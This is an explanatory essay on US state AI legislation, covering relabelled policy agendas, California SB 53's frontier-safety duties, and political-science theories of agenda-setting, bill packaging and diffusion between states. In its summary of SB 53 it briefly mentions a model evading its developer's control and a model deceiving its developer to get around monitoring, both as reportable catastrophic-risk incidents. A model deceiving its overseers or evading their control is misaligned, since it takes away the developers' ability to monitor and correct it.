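# Existing policy goals presented as AI regulation, and their effect on frontier-safety law

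## What counts as a relabelled agenda and what counts as a frontier-safety rule

US state legislatures have routinely considered AI bills since about 2023. Congress has passed narrow statutes that touch on AI, such as the Take It Down Act on intimate images posted without the subject's consent, but no general AI law. The states therefore write many of the rules for companies that build or use AI. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) describes a year in which 38 states enacted roughly 100 AI bills.

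Many of these bills address issues that legislators and interest groups argued about long before chatbots existed, such as discrimination in hiring, children's safety online and the price of groceries. An *older agenda* is a policy goal that already had a coalition and a preferred remedy before the AI bill in question. *Relabelling* means presenting an older agenda as AI regulation. The term is not meant as an accusation, since a relabelled bill can be sincere and can be good law.

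A much smaller set of bills addresses the risk that the most capable AI models could cause mass deaths, or help someone cause them. The same legislatures consider both sets in the same few months of the year, so what happens to one can depend on the other.

### Six kinds of AI bill

Automated-decision bills cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. Under Colorado's 2026 law, for example, a company must tell people when such a system materially influences the decision. It must also explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days and let the person ask for human review (official summary, Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

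Chatbot bills mostly concern "companion" chatbots, which sustain a human-like relationship over many conversations. California's SB 243 was one of the first. It and a similar New York law require operators to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026).

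Synthetic media bills cover fake images, video and voices. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice as well as their name and likeness, and makes anyone who uses AI to clone a voice without permission liable in court. Pricing bills cover algorithms that use personal data to set a different price for each customer. New York's § 349-a requires businesses that do this to disclose it, but the law firm Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026) points out that customers may have no right to opt out.

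Government-use bills govern how state agencies use AI. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa say these were the largest group in 2025 and mention a New York law that requires agencies to disclose their AI tools and forbids them to use AI to override union contracts or displace workers. Frontier-model bills put duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The usual reference point is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025.

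The line between a relabelled agenda and a frontier-safety rule is blurry. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorts one year's bills into at least eighteen types, and some bills fall into several. Vermont's H.341, for example, combines rules for automated decisions with rules for the large models those decisions rely on.

### Frontier models and the duties of their developers

People in the field do not agree on how to define "frontier AI". *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on relative capability, dangerous capability and the amount of computation used in training. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading AI companies agreed to a relative definition, which covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This definition adjusts automatically as the technology advances, but a company cannot easily check in advance whether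 it covers a given model.

State legislators have mostly preferred to define frontier models by a numerical threshold. California's SB 53, as published in the policy database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

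A fixed compute threshold can become outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, so a law aimed at a handful of models could come to cover many more. The threshold could also miss a dangerous model if a new training method needs less compute. To address this, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions.

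A *frontier-safety provision* imposes a legal duty on developers of frontier models in order to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. The same few duties recur from bill to bill, and the table gives California's version of each.

| Duty | What the developer must do in California |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write down how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks, follow that document, and review it at least once a year |
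| Publication | Post the framework online, with redactions where trade secrets or security require them, and justify any material change within 30 days |
| Risk assessment | Describe how it judges whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and summarise its assessments when it releases a new model |
| Mitigation | Describe the safeguards that follow from those assessments, and how it reviews them before release |
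| Incident reporting | Report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Let employees report dangers to the authorities without retaliation, and inform them of that right |
| Audit | No outside audit required; disclose how far outside evaluators took part |

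*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine texts: six state bills, a European code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from the AI company Anthropic. All nine include the first four duties in the table. Most also require security measures, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. The texts differ on audits, which a 2026 Illinois bill makes compulsory.

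These duties are lighter than they may look, because the company writes its own standard and the law then holds the company to it. California does not set an acceptable level of risk.

SB 53 also addresses much larger harms than the other five kinds of bill. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

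By contrast, a rejected loan applicant is an identifiable person who knows about the rejection and can appeal or complain, and the natural target for the rule is the lender using the system. In Washington and Oregon, a person harmed by a companion chatbot will be able to sue for damages. Remedies after the harm are not a reliable answer to an engineered epidemic, because compensation would be close to useless and the developer may be the only party able to detect the danger beforehand. Frontier-safety provisions therefore apply before anyone is hurt. In California, for example, a developer's model deceiving it to get around monitoring is a reportable incident if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

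Jamison and Palacios Figueroa found that states in 2025 regulated mostly where harms were easy to see and rules were easy to enforce. Frontier rules are harder to win support for because they target catastrophes that have not happened, which makes the harms hard to see and the rules hard to enforce.

### Three tests for relabelling

The case for calling a bill a relabelled agenda is strong if its goal predates the bill, its backers are largely the coalition that already supported that goal, and its remedy would make sense without AI. An old goal alone is weak evidence, since almost every AI bill serves some purpose that somebody already held.

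The following invented bill meets all three tests. A motorists' association has been trying since 2008 to get rid of speed cameras, with help from lawyers who defend drivers. In 2026, the legislator who usually sponsors its bills files an Artificial Intelligence in Traffic Enforcement Act, under which no camera fine is valid unless a police officer saw the offence. The goal is eighteen years old, the backers are the same people, and the officer requirement would have blocked fines from a film camera in 1995 just as well.

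Suppose the bill instead required cities to measure how often the plate-reading software misreads a plate, and to cancel fines when the error rate is too high. The association still wants fewer cameras, but this remedy is about the software, so calling the bill relabelled is much less convincing.

The remedy test is easy to misapply because new rules usually take old forms. Gluck and colleagues trace the disclosure duties in recent AI laws to privacy principles from 1973 and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. CSIS notes that the 72-hour reporting deadline in some frontier bills also appears in data-breach rules. A familiar form is not enough to meet the test. The remedy must still have something to act on without the AI. The police officer would, but a test of a model's bioweapons knowledge would have no model to examine.

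That also shows why frontier-safety provisions mostly fall outside the definition. Their goal is old in a sense, since people opposed biological weapons before AI, but the coalition behind them is fairly new. CSIS describes much the same AI researchers, companies and civil-society groups working on successive frontier texts between 2023 and 2025. The core remedy is a plan for assessing and containing a particular model, which would have nothing to apply to without that model.

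Supporters of an older agenda can fairly reply that AI can make an old problem worse, so an old goal may legitimately need an AI rule. Imitating a singer's voice once took a skilled impersonator, but cheap cloning software lets people without that skill do it, and makes it more common. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It serves one of the oldest aims in law, compensating injured people, but the clause would have no purpose without AI. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa also point out that responsibility is harder to assign when developers, companies using the system and data suppliers have each contributed a part.

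The reply is correct but limited. The three tests show where a bill came from, and a bill that meets all of them can still be needed. Whether AI has changed the problem enough to justify a separate rule depends on facts such as how many voices people clone or how many plates the software misreads.

### How a bill becomes law, and how federal law can override it

State procedures differ in detail but follow a common pattern. The Washington State Legislature's *How a bill becomes a law* describes it. A legislator introduces a bill in one chamber, whose leaders send it to a committee, usually by subject. The committee can approve, rewrite or reject the bill, or do nothing. In Washington, a rules committee then decides which bills reach the full chamber, and it can also do nothing. Members debate, amend and vote on the bill, which then goes through the same steps in the other chamber. Both chambers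 must agree on one text before the governor can sign or veto it. In Washington, a two-thirds vote in each chamber overrides a veto.

Colorado's automated-decision bill went from introduction to signature in 13 days, but legislators had been arguing over the law it replaced since 2024. A senator introduced the bill on May 1, 2026. A Senate committee amended it on May 5, and the Senate passed it 34 to 1 on May 7. The House passed an amended version 57 to 6 on May 9. The Senate accepted the changes on May 12, and the governor signed the bill on May 14.

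Only a fraction of California bills reach a floor vote, and each member may introduce no more than 35 in a two-year session, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) notes that Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota did not convene in 2026 because their legislatures meet every other year. A bill that runs out of time in those states has a long wait before legislators can consider it again.

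Federal law can override even an enacted state law on the same matter, which is called *preemption*. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) trace this power to the Constitution's Supremacy Clause in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by stating in a statute which ones it overrides. Courts can also find that preemption is implied, either because federal rules already cover the whole field or because a state law conflicts with them. A conflict exists when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. A savings clause protects listed kinds of state law from preemption.

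Much depends on whether federal law sets a ceiling that states may not exceed or a floor that they may build on. At the end of November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). None of these was a statute. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) takes the usual view that overriding the California and New York frontier laws would generally require an act of Congress.

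### Three effects on frontier safety

*Crowding out* happens when a frontier-safety provision fails, or nobody files it, because other AI bills took the time, votes or attention it needed. The best evidence would be a frontier bill that had support but never got a hearing while the same committee worked through other AI bills, ideally with a sponsor or chair on record giving that as the reason. Bills that nobody filed are harder to study, and would require evidence from interviews or comparisons of similar states.

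A session full of chatbot and child-safety bills is not, by itself, strong evidence that they displaced frontier-safety bills. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, write that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen in state capitols", but they also list six states with new frontier bills. The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety, and Babwah Brennen suspects that this sort of federal pressure helped shape what states enacted. If so, chatbot laws may have fared better than frontier laws without displacing them.

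*Dilution* happens when a frontier-safety provision survives in weaker form because legislators bargained it against other goals. Successive drafts show the weakening but rarely the bargain. For example, California's SB 53 gained a compulsory outside audit in July 2025 and lost it before the final text. If companies opposed the audit and won, that is ordinary lobbying. To call it dilution, one would want evidence of a trade, such as an amendment that dropped the audit and added another group's demand, or a negotiator's account of such a deal.

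*Carrying forward* happens when a frontier-safety provision advances because it is paired with a more popular goal. Putting the two in one bill is not enough to show this. A convincing case would be a provision that failed on its own, then passed in the same legislature as part of a child-protection bill, with votes from legislators who had opposed it the first time.

One outcome can fit more than one of these descriptions. In 2026 Connecticut enacted whistleblower protection for employees of frontier developers, but no requirements for risk assessments, incident reports or audits. That might be a weakened frontier law, or a single provision that passed because of support for other measures. A researcher could tell which only from the drafts, the votes and the negotiators' accounts.

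## Why existing goals get attached to a new issue

Legislators were attaching old goals to new issues long before AI, and political scientists have tried to explain this since the 1970s. They disagree about how much of it is deliberate. Their theories also imply different outcomes for a frontier-safety provision when other goals compete for the same bills.

### Solutions that look for problems

In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), Cohen, March and Olsen argued that in many organisations, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision arrive more or less independently. This differs from the usual view, in which people notice a problem, compare some solutions and pick one. They had universities in mind, where goals are vague, nobody fully understands how the place gets its results, and people drift in and out of meetings. They compared each occasion for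 a decision to a garbage can, into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have with them.

The model's best-known idea is that solutions look for problems, meaning that a solution is "somebody's product" and its owner would like to use it. A group that has wanted stricter disclosure rules for lenders for twenty years already has a written proposal, and a hearing on AI in lending gives the group a chance to present it. This can happen without planning or bad faith.

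Cohen and his co-authors also built a computer simulation with ten decisions, twenty problems and ten participants. Participants have limited energy, and a decision takes more of it when more problems are attached. In each of twenty periods, participants and problems move to whichever open decision looks closest to completion. On average across 324 set-ups, the simulated organisations made nine of the ten decisions but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Many decisions went through only because the problems had not reached them yet or had already moved to another decision.

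When any problem could attach to any decision, 26% of decisions solved a problem, compared with 58% when each problem could attach to only one decision. A general AI bill looks more like the first case, because AI touches almost every subject a legislature handles.

The simulation does not test the theory's famous claim, that existing solutions get attached to new problems, because it simplifies the stream of solutions to a fixed number. Evidence for that claim has to come from the history of real proposals. If the theory is right about a relabelled bill, the remedy should be older than the sponsor's interest in AI, and the same people should have proposed it for other problems before. If the sponsor started with a harm from AI and compared several remedies, the theory is wrong about that bill.

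### Windows and entrepreneurs

John Kingdon adapted the garbage can model to the US federal government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). His *multiple streams* theory divides policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, a disaster or an alarming statistic makes officials notice a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

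When the three streams come together, a *policy window* opens, usually for a short time. A *policy entrepreneur*, someone who has invested time and reputation in a proposal, can then present it as the answer to the current problem. Kingdon's entrepreneur matches the solution to the problem deliberately, whereas in the 1972 model the match depends mostly on timing.

A policy window for AI bills opened in state legislatures around 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology familiar to legislators. If Kingdon's theory is right, most of the first bills would be proposals that specialists and advocates already had. Kingdon also described spillovers, in which success on one subject makes a window on a related subject more likely, partly because the winners can reuse their coalition and arguments. For example, passing a chatbot law could make it easier to pass a frontier-safety law.

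The theory makes testable claims about timing. Successful proposals should predate the window and pass soon after it opens, and similar proposals without an active entrepreneur should do worse. To test these claims properly, a researcher has to identify an open window before knowing which bills pass. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (Martino et al., 2026) applies Kingdon's framework to a proposed age-rating system for songs and concludes that a window "may be approaching". This conclusion is hard to disprove, because if the system does not become law, Martino et al. can say that the streams have not converged yet.

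### Policy images, venues and subsystems

A *policy subsystem* is the set of officials, groups and usual remedies that dominate one policy area, such as insurance. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in the early 1990s that a subsystem keeps control as long as other people accept its *policy image* (the prevailing way of understanding the subject) and decisions stay in a friendly *venue* (an institution with the authority to make them).

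Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case is civilian nuclear power in the United States. In the 1950s its image was one of cheap energy and progress, and a small group of federal officials and members of Congress made the decisions. Critics then drew attention to accidents and waste. That gave other committees, the courts and state regulators a reason to get involved, and their involvement brought the critics more publicity. Baumgartner and Jones wrote, in a passage that Hudson quotes in *Subsystem collapse*, that a change of venue "can lead to dramatic reversals in policy outcomes". They expect the same institutions to produce long periods of little change and occasional large shifts, a pattern that *Essays on Policy Dynamics* calls punctuated equilibrium.

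*Venue shopping* is the search for a friendlier institution to decide an issue. *Subsystem shopping*, a term introduced by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, means placing a new issue in whichever existing policy subsystem offers the best chance of success. This changes what the issue is supposed to be about, which affects who takes an interest in it and which remedies seem normal.

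Suppose a tenants' group wants limits on software that scores rental applicants, and the state's housing committee rejects its bill. If the group takes the same arguments to the attorney general, it is venue shopping. If it instead describes the score as a kind of credit report, it is subsystem shopping, because it moves the issue into consumer finance, where people routinely have the right to see and correct their files and landlords have less influence. This is true even if the same legislators vote on the new bill. The two strategies often go together, since a new description can send a bill to a different committee.

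AI suits this strategy because it started without a policy subsystem of its own. Jacobson and colleagues argue that this made compromise easier between 2019 and 2022, and that compromise became harder as AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed. A group that is shopping for a friendly subsystem should describe the same software differently in different states, depending on which subsystem is friendliest in each. If the description and the remedy are the same everywhere, copying is a better explanation.

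In frontier safety, a duty to report dangerous incidents could likewise belong to consumer protection, national security or emergency management. California chose its emergency services office, which fits an image of AI as a public hazard, but that alone does not show that anyone was looking for a favorable venue.

### Moral and commercial allies

In the 1970s, Bruce Yandle reviewed costly regulations as a government economist. To his surprise, companies sometimes worried that he would get rid of the rules they had to follow. He explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Legislators could give both groups what they wanted while talking only about the Baptists.

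Yandle restated the theory more sharply in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), arguing that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it, and that neither moral arguments nor money is enough alone. He added that the commercial group cares mostly about the details. For example, bootleggers wanted the bars closed on Sunday, but a ban on Sunday drinking would have ruined them.

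His best example is a 1977 federal rule that made every new coal-fired power plant install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups supported the rule, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states. A simple limit on emissions would have let plants comply by buying cleaner coal from the West, so the eastern producers had a strong interest in requiring scrubbers instead.

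Yandle's theory predicts that a lasting rule has a commercial backer who gains from its specific wording. But nearly every rule benefits somebody, so finding a beneficiary afterwards is weak evidence for it. Yandle wrote that once you know the theory, bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere", and *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a paper by another regulatory economist, calls the pattern universal. To test the theory fairly, a researcher would also look for rules that lasted without a commercial backer and, where a company or group did benefit, check whether it lobbied for the clause that helps it.

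### Travelling inside a larger bill

Linking a goal to an issue matters most when several goals end up in one bill, because legislators then have to accept or reject the whole package.

*Hitching a Ride* (Krutz, 2001) studies omnibus bills, the largest packages in Congress. Party leaders start with a core that has wide support, often the budget, and add measures from unrelated policy areas. Most members pay attention to the core and know little about the additions. In 1982, for example, an airport programme had stalled because its direction was controversial and nine committees had a say in it. Senate leaders added it to a tax bill that was already on its way to passing.

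Krutz followed 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered between 1979 and 1994. Leaders attached 511 of them (16%) to omnibus bills. Of the attached bills, 98% became law, compared with 28% of the others.

The gap does not measure the effect of attachment, since leaders chose what to attach and may have picked measures that already had good prospects. Some of Krutz's other results make it less likely that this selection explains the whole gap. Opposition in Congress raised a bill's probability of attachment by up to 30 percentage points, and opposition from the president raised it by up to 39. Bills whose subject was scattered across many committees were also more likely to be attached, which is relevant to AI. Prominence cut the probability by up to 48 points. Krutz's explanation is that members and presidents want a proper say on big changes, and leaders risk a revolt or a veto if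 they hide too much.

Smaller additions are even more common. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson (2019) looked for "hitchhikers", bills that become law as provisions of other bills. They used software to compare the wording of apparently failed bills with the wording of enacted laws. They report in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* that about half of the bills that became law over two decades did so as hitchhikers. The true share is probably higher, because they counted only complete bills from the same two-year Congress. Counting hitchhikers doubled the number of members with at least one success, and many of the additional members belonged to the minority party. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own.

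Their most striking example is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It began as a seven-page bill about mortgage help for military personnel and ended up about 900 pages long. No Republican voted for it, yet it contained many provisions that Republicans had proposed first. *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, a more recent paper by Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, finds that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own, with large differences between policy areas.

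Leaders sometimes combine measures as an open trade. Meinke, writing about House procedure, describes how Republican leaders in the 1990s joined a popular tax cut to a minimum-wage increase that most of their party had voted against. President Clinton signed the combined bill. Other combinations depend on the public not noticing. In *Frankenstein's bills*, Kellogg (2026) argues that voters look at a bill's title and main provisions, which leaves legislators free to use the secondary provisions for interest groups.

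All of this evidence comes from Congress and may not apply fully to the states. Many state constitutions limit a bill to a single subject, which makes it harder to combine unrelated measures in a 900-page bill. But "artificial intelligence" is a broad subject, and a bill with that title could include rules for chatbots, hiring software and frontier models.

If the hitchhiking research applies to AI bills, a modest frontier-safety provision should be more likely to pass inside a popular bill than a similar provision is on its own. It should also be more likely to pass than a well-known provision inside a popular bill. The best comparison would use provisions that had about the same support beforehand, since otherwise researchers would only be observing that leaders attach provisions they expect to pass.

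### Additions that sink a bill

An addition can also cause a bill to fail when it would otherwise have passed, in which case it is called a *killer amendment*. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, set out three conditions for this. The original bill must be able to beat the status quo, the amended bill to beat the original, and the status quo to beat the amended bill.

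This can happen when legislators are split into three groups. In a hypothetical case, each group has a third of the votes on a state frontier-safety bill, and an opponent of the bill proposes an amendment that would let job applicants sue over biased hiring software.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who want only the frontier rules | Original bill | No law | Amended bill |
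| Members who want both | Amended bill | Original bill | No law |
| Opponents of the frontier rules | No law | Amended bill | Original bill |

Without the amendment, the first two groups would pass the bill. If the amendment is offered, the second and third groups vote to add it. The first group prefers no law to the amended bill, so it joins the opponents on the final vote and the bill fails. This is the worst outcome for the members who wanted both, and their votes for the amendment helped cause it.

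They could easily have prevented this by voting against an amendment they liked, as can any majority that recognizes a killer amendment. But such votes are hard to explain to constituents. A member who votes against a right to sue over discrimination may not be able to persuade them that it was a tactic. This is why killer amendments seem to work only on issues that voters feel strongly about and understand immediately. Jenkins and Munger, in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (2003), found that every successful killer amendment then known to researchers had involved race. The most famous is the Powell Amendment of the 1950s, which would have denied federal school-construction money to states that kept their schools segregated.

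Amendments rarely cause a bill's defeat. In *"Killer" Amendments in Congress* (1999), Wilkerson examined 76 alleged killer amendments from the mid-1990s and could not attribute any bill's defeat to one. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched House votes from 1953 to 2004 and found 134 measures that lost on final passage. The House had adopted amendments to 26 of these in recorded votes, and only five appeared to have been defeated because of an amendment. Their method cannot detect bills that leaders never brought to a vote for fear of such an amendment.

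The first condition is the hardest to check, because the House rarely votes on the original version. Scholars argued for years over whether the school bill had majority support before the Powell Amendment, until others found advance vote counts suggesting that it did. The same problem will arise for any AI bill that fails after gaining a popular addition.

The third condition distinguishes killing a bill from weakening it. If the first group in the example disliked the lawsuits but still preferred the amended bill to no bill, the bill would pass. Its frontier duties would stay the same unless negotiators softened them to keep that group's votes.

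### What the theories predict for frontier safety

| Theory | Likely effect on a frontier-safety provision | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Garbage can | Crowding out when a session is full of AI bills | Frontier bills do as well in busy sessions as in quiet ones |
| Multiple streams | Carrying forward after a shock if supporters have a text ready; crowding out if another group's text fills the window | Timing and prepared texts make no difference |
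| Images, venues and subsystem shopping | Carrying forward in a friendly subsystem; dilution where the usual remedies do not fit the risk | Changing the description or the forum leaves the support and the remedy unchanged |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | Carrying forward, with dilution in the details that matter to a commercial backer | The law lasts without such a backer, or with its main clauses intact against the backer's wishes |
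| Omnibus bills and hitchhikers | Carrying forward for small, quiet provisions | Attached provisions do no better than similar ones that stand alone |
| Killer amendments | Outright failure, but rarely | The bill lacked a majority before the amendment, or passes with it |

Two of these theories disagree about what happens when people add many goals to one bill. In the garbage can model, every extra problem makes the decision harder, but in Krutz's data, bills full of unrelated additions nearly always pass. The results probably differ because party leaders in Krutz's cases choose the additions and can keep out anything that would endanger the bill, while nobody is in charge in the garbage can model. A frontier provision should therefore be safer in a package that a strong legislative leader assembles than in a general AI bill that every member can amend.

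Publicity is another point of conflict. Kingdon's policy entrepreneur needs a problem that people are worried about, while a provision added to someone else's bill does best if few people notice it. An AI disaster might open a policy window for a full frontier-safety law but also make the subject too prominent to add to another bill unnoticed. This suggests that whistleblower protection or a narrow reporting duty would be easier to attach to other bills than compulsory audits, even if audits would do more for safety.

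"Bootleggers and Baptists" fits the existing frontier laws imperfectly. In its simplest version, large AI companies would support safety rules because the cost falls harder on small competitors, but SB 53's revenue threshold spares most of those competitors from its heaviest duties. A large company could still have a commercial reason to support the law, such as preferring to write its own safety framework rather than follow a regulator's. Evidence of such a motive has to come from what companies asked for while legislators were drafting the bill.

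An analyst can easily switch between these theories until one fits the outcome. A frontier provision's passage can be attributed to an open policy window or a bootlegger's support, and its failure to a crowded session. The research on killer amendments is the hardest to misuse this way, because most suspected cases fail its strict conditions. Kingdon's and Yandle's theories are much easier to satisfy. To apply them fairly to an AI bill, an analyst has to name the window or commercial backer that supposedly mattered, then check the dates, drafts and lobbying records for evidence that it did not.

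## How bills are copied from state to state

The theories in the previous section mostly explain what happens inside one legislature. Legislators also copy AI bills from other states, so a group with a finished text and allies in many states can have its bill filed in several of them in the same year. *Policy diffusion* occurs when one government's policy choice changes the chance that another adopts the same policy.

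### Four ways a policy spreads

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes four ways that policies spread between governments. *Learning* means that officials adopt a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere. *Competition* means that they weigh the economic gains and losses, given what nearby governments have done. For example, a town may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can drive to a nearby town that allows it. *Imitation* means that officials want their government to resemble another one, whether or not the policy worked there. *Coercion* means that another government applies pressure, as when Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states with a low drinking age.

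They tested all four on antismoking laws in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. The laws restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. For each year, they estimated the odds that a city without a given law would adopt it.

| Mechanism | What they measured | Effect on the odds of adoption, tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population living under other cities' laws | 49% higher for each 10-point rise |
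| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the law, relative to the city's own | 33% lower for a one-standard-deviation rise |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city had the law | Three times as high |
| Coercion | Whether the state had its own law, and whether it barred local ones | 26% lower with a state law; 94% lower with a ban on local laws |

Testing each mechanism alone exaggerates some of them, because a larger neighbour's smoking ban can prompt imitation but also provides an example to learn from and changes the competition. When Shipan and Volden put all four mechanisms in one model, the effect of imitation shrank most, and much of what had looked like imitation was learning. Having a larger neighbour with a ban multiplied the odds of adoption by about 1.6, instead of three when imitation was tested alone.

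They also used timing to distinguish imitation from learning and competition. A city that wants to resemble a leading city copies it quickly or moves on to something else, whereas evidence that a law works stays useful for years. When they predicted adoption from conditions two years earlier, the imitation effect fell by nearly half, and the learning and competition effects fell by less than a quarter.

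The measure of learning is the weakest part of the design. It shows how many people live under the law elsewhere, which means officials could have learned from it, not that they did. Shipan and Volden defend the measure by arguing that health research had found these laws effective and that cities rarely repealed them. Neither argument applies to frontier-safety laws, which are very new and target catastrophes that have not happened. Legislators can learn whether a governor signed such a law and whether companies complied, but not yet whether it prevented anything.

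Coercion had the largest effect, and it stopped laws from spreading. The tobacco industry sought state laws that barred local ones because it was losing in the cities. Federal preemption of state AI laws would block state laws in the same way.

### Separate reactions to the same event

Two states can pass similar laws without either influencing the other. ChatGPT became available in every state in late 2022, and legislators in many of them might have written chatbot bills even without knowing about each other's. That would not be diffusion, which political scientists define as a consequence of interdependence, according to *Transnational diffusion*.

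To separate the two, Shipan and Volden controlled for local conditions that could make cities act alike, such as income, education and the share of residents working in health care. They also included a separate term for each year, which accounts for any event that affected all cities equally. If a city is still more likely to act after its nearest larger neighbour does, a national event is a poor explanation. But these controls can miss an event that affected neighbouring places more than distant ones, such as a local scandal.

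A third possibility is that both states copied the same outside group. Garrett and Jansa, writing for the LSE (2015), reported that on two issues they studied, legislators tended to start from an interest group's text rather than another state's law. A map of adoptions would show the policy moving from state to state, although the states may have paid each other little attention.

School guidance on AI shows how states can respond to the same event and also copy from the same source. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico, all published after ChatGPT's release. It found that 78% cited TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative, and that some states reproduced its model guidance almost word for word. Wisconsin acknowledged that some of its material was "borrowed from" Washington. The states' priorities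 were unrelated to their demographics, capacity or party control. ChatGPT's release probably explains why so many education departments wrote guidance at about the same time, but not why some of them used the same wording.

Education departments often cite their sources. Bills rarely do, so researchers have to find the sources by comparing texts.

### Who writes model bills, and who uses them

A *model bill* is template legislation written to be introduced in several legislatures. The best-studied source is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973 and which now also writes model bills on AI. Hertel-Fernandez's *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014) describes how ALEC works. Its members are about 2,000 state legislators, mostly Republicans, who pay $50 a year, and several hundred companies, which pay $7,000 to $25,000. Task forces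 drawn from both groups draft the bills, and ALEC's board approves them. ALEC also answers legislators' research questions and supplies witnesses for hearings. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he would take ideas home from ALEC meetings and "disguise them a little bit".

The State Innovation Exchange is roughly ALEC's liberal counterpart. Civil-rights organisations and individual companies have written model bills on AI. Legislators also share drafts directly, as members of a multistate working group did before Colorado's 2024 AI law.

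Hertel-Fernandez argues that model bills appeal most to legislators who lack the time and staff to write their own. A bill requires research, legal drafting, talking points and expert witnesses. If a group supplies all of these, its preferred bill takes less work than any other bill the legislator could work on.

To test this, he combined a leaked list of ALEC's 1995 successes with a survey of state legislators from the same year. ALEC counted 231 enactments in 49 states (Kentucky's legislature did not meet), and the median state enacted three. His model predicts about 14 enactments where legislators spent the least time on policy compared with campaigning and constituents' problems, and about two where they spent the most. The predicted effect of legislative resources also varied with ideology. Moving from the best-resourced legislature to the worst-resourced added eleven predicted enactments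 in the most conservative state but only three in the most liberal, a difference he could not distinguish from zero.

That last result suggests that a shortage of staff makes legislators more dependent on groups they already agree with, rather than willing to adopt any bill they receive. The evidence is limited because it covers one year and relies on ALEC's own count, and ALEC used its successes to recruit companies. But a separate analysis of individual sponsors in ten states found a similar pattern. Junior legislators without leadership positions, who have less help, were more likely to sponsor ALEC bills, as were Republicans and conservatives.

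Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, studied copying more generally, including from other states' laws. They collected nearly 400 bills on twelve policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. They scored each new law's similarity to every earlier state's version from 0 to 100 and kept the highest score. Better-resourced legislatures copied less. Their model predicts a score about 21 points lower in California, which has the most professional legislature, than in New Hampshire, which has the least professional. With another common index of professionalism, the predicted gap was 14 points.

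They suspected that staff spending was the reason. When they included staff spending, session length and salaries in the same model, only staff spending had a significant effect. That effect was not significant in a version of the model with weaker statistical assumptions, so the explanation is plausible but unsettled.

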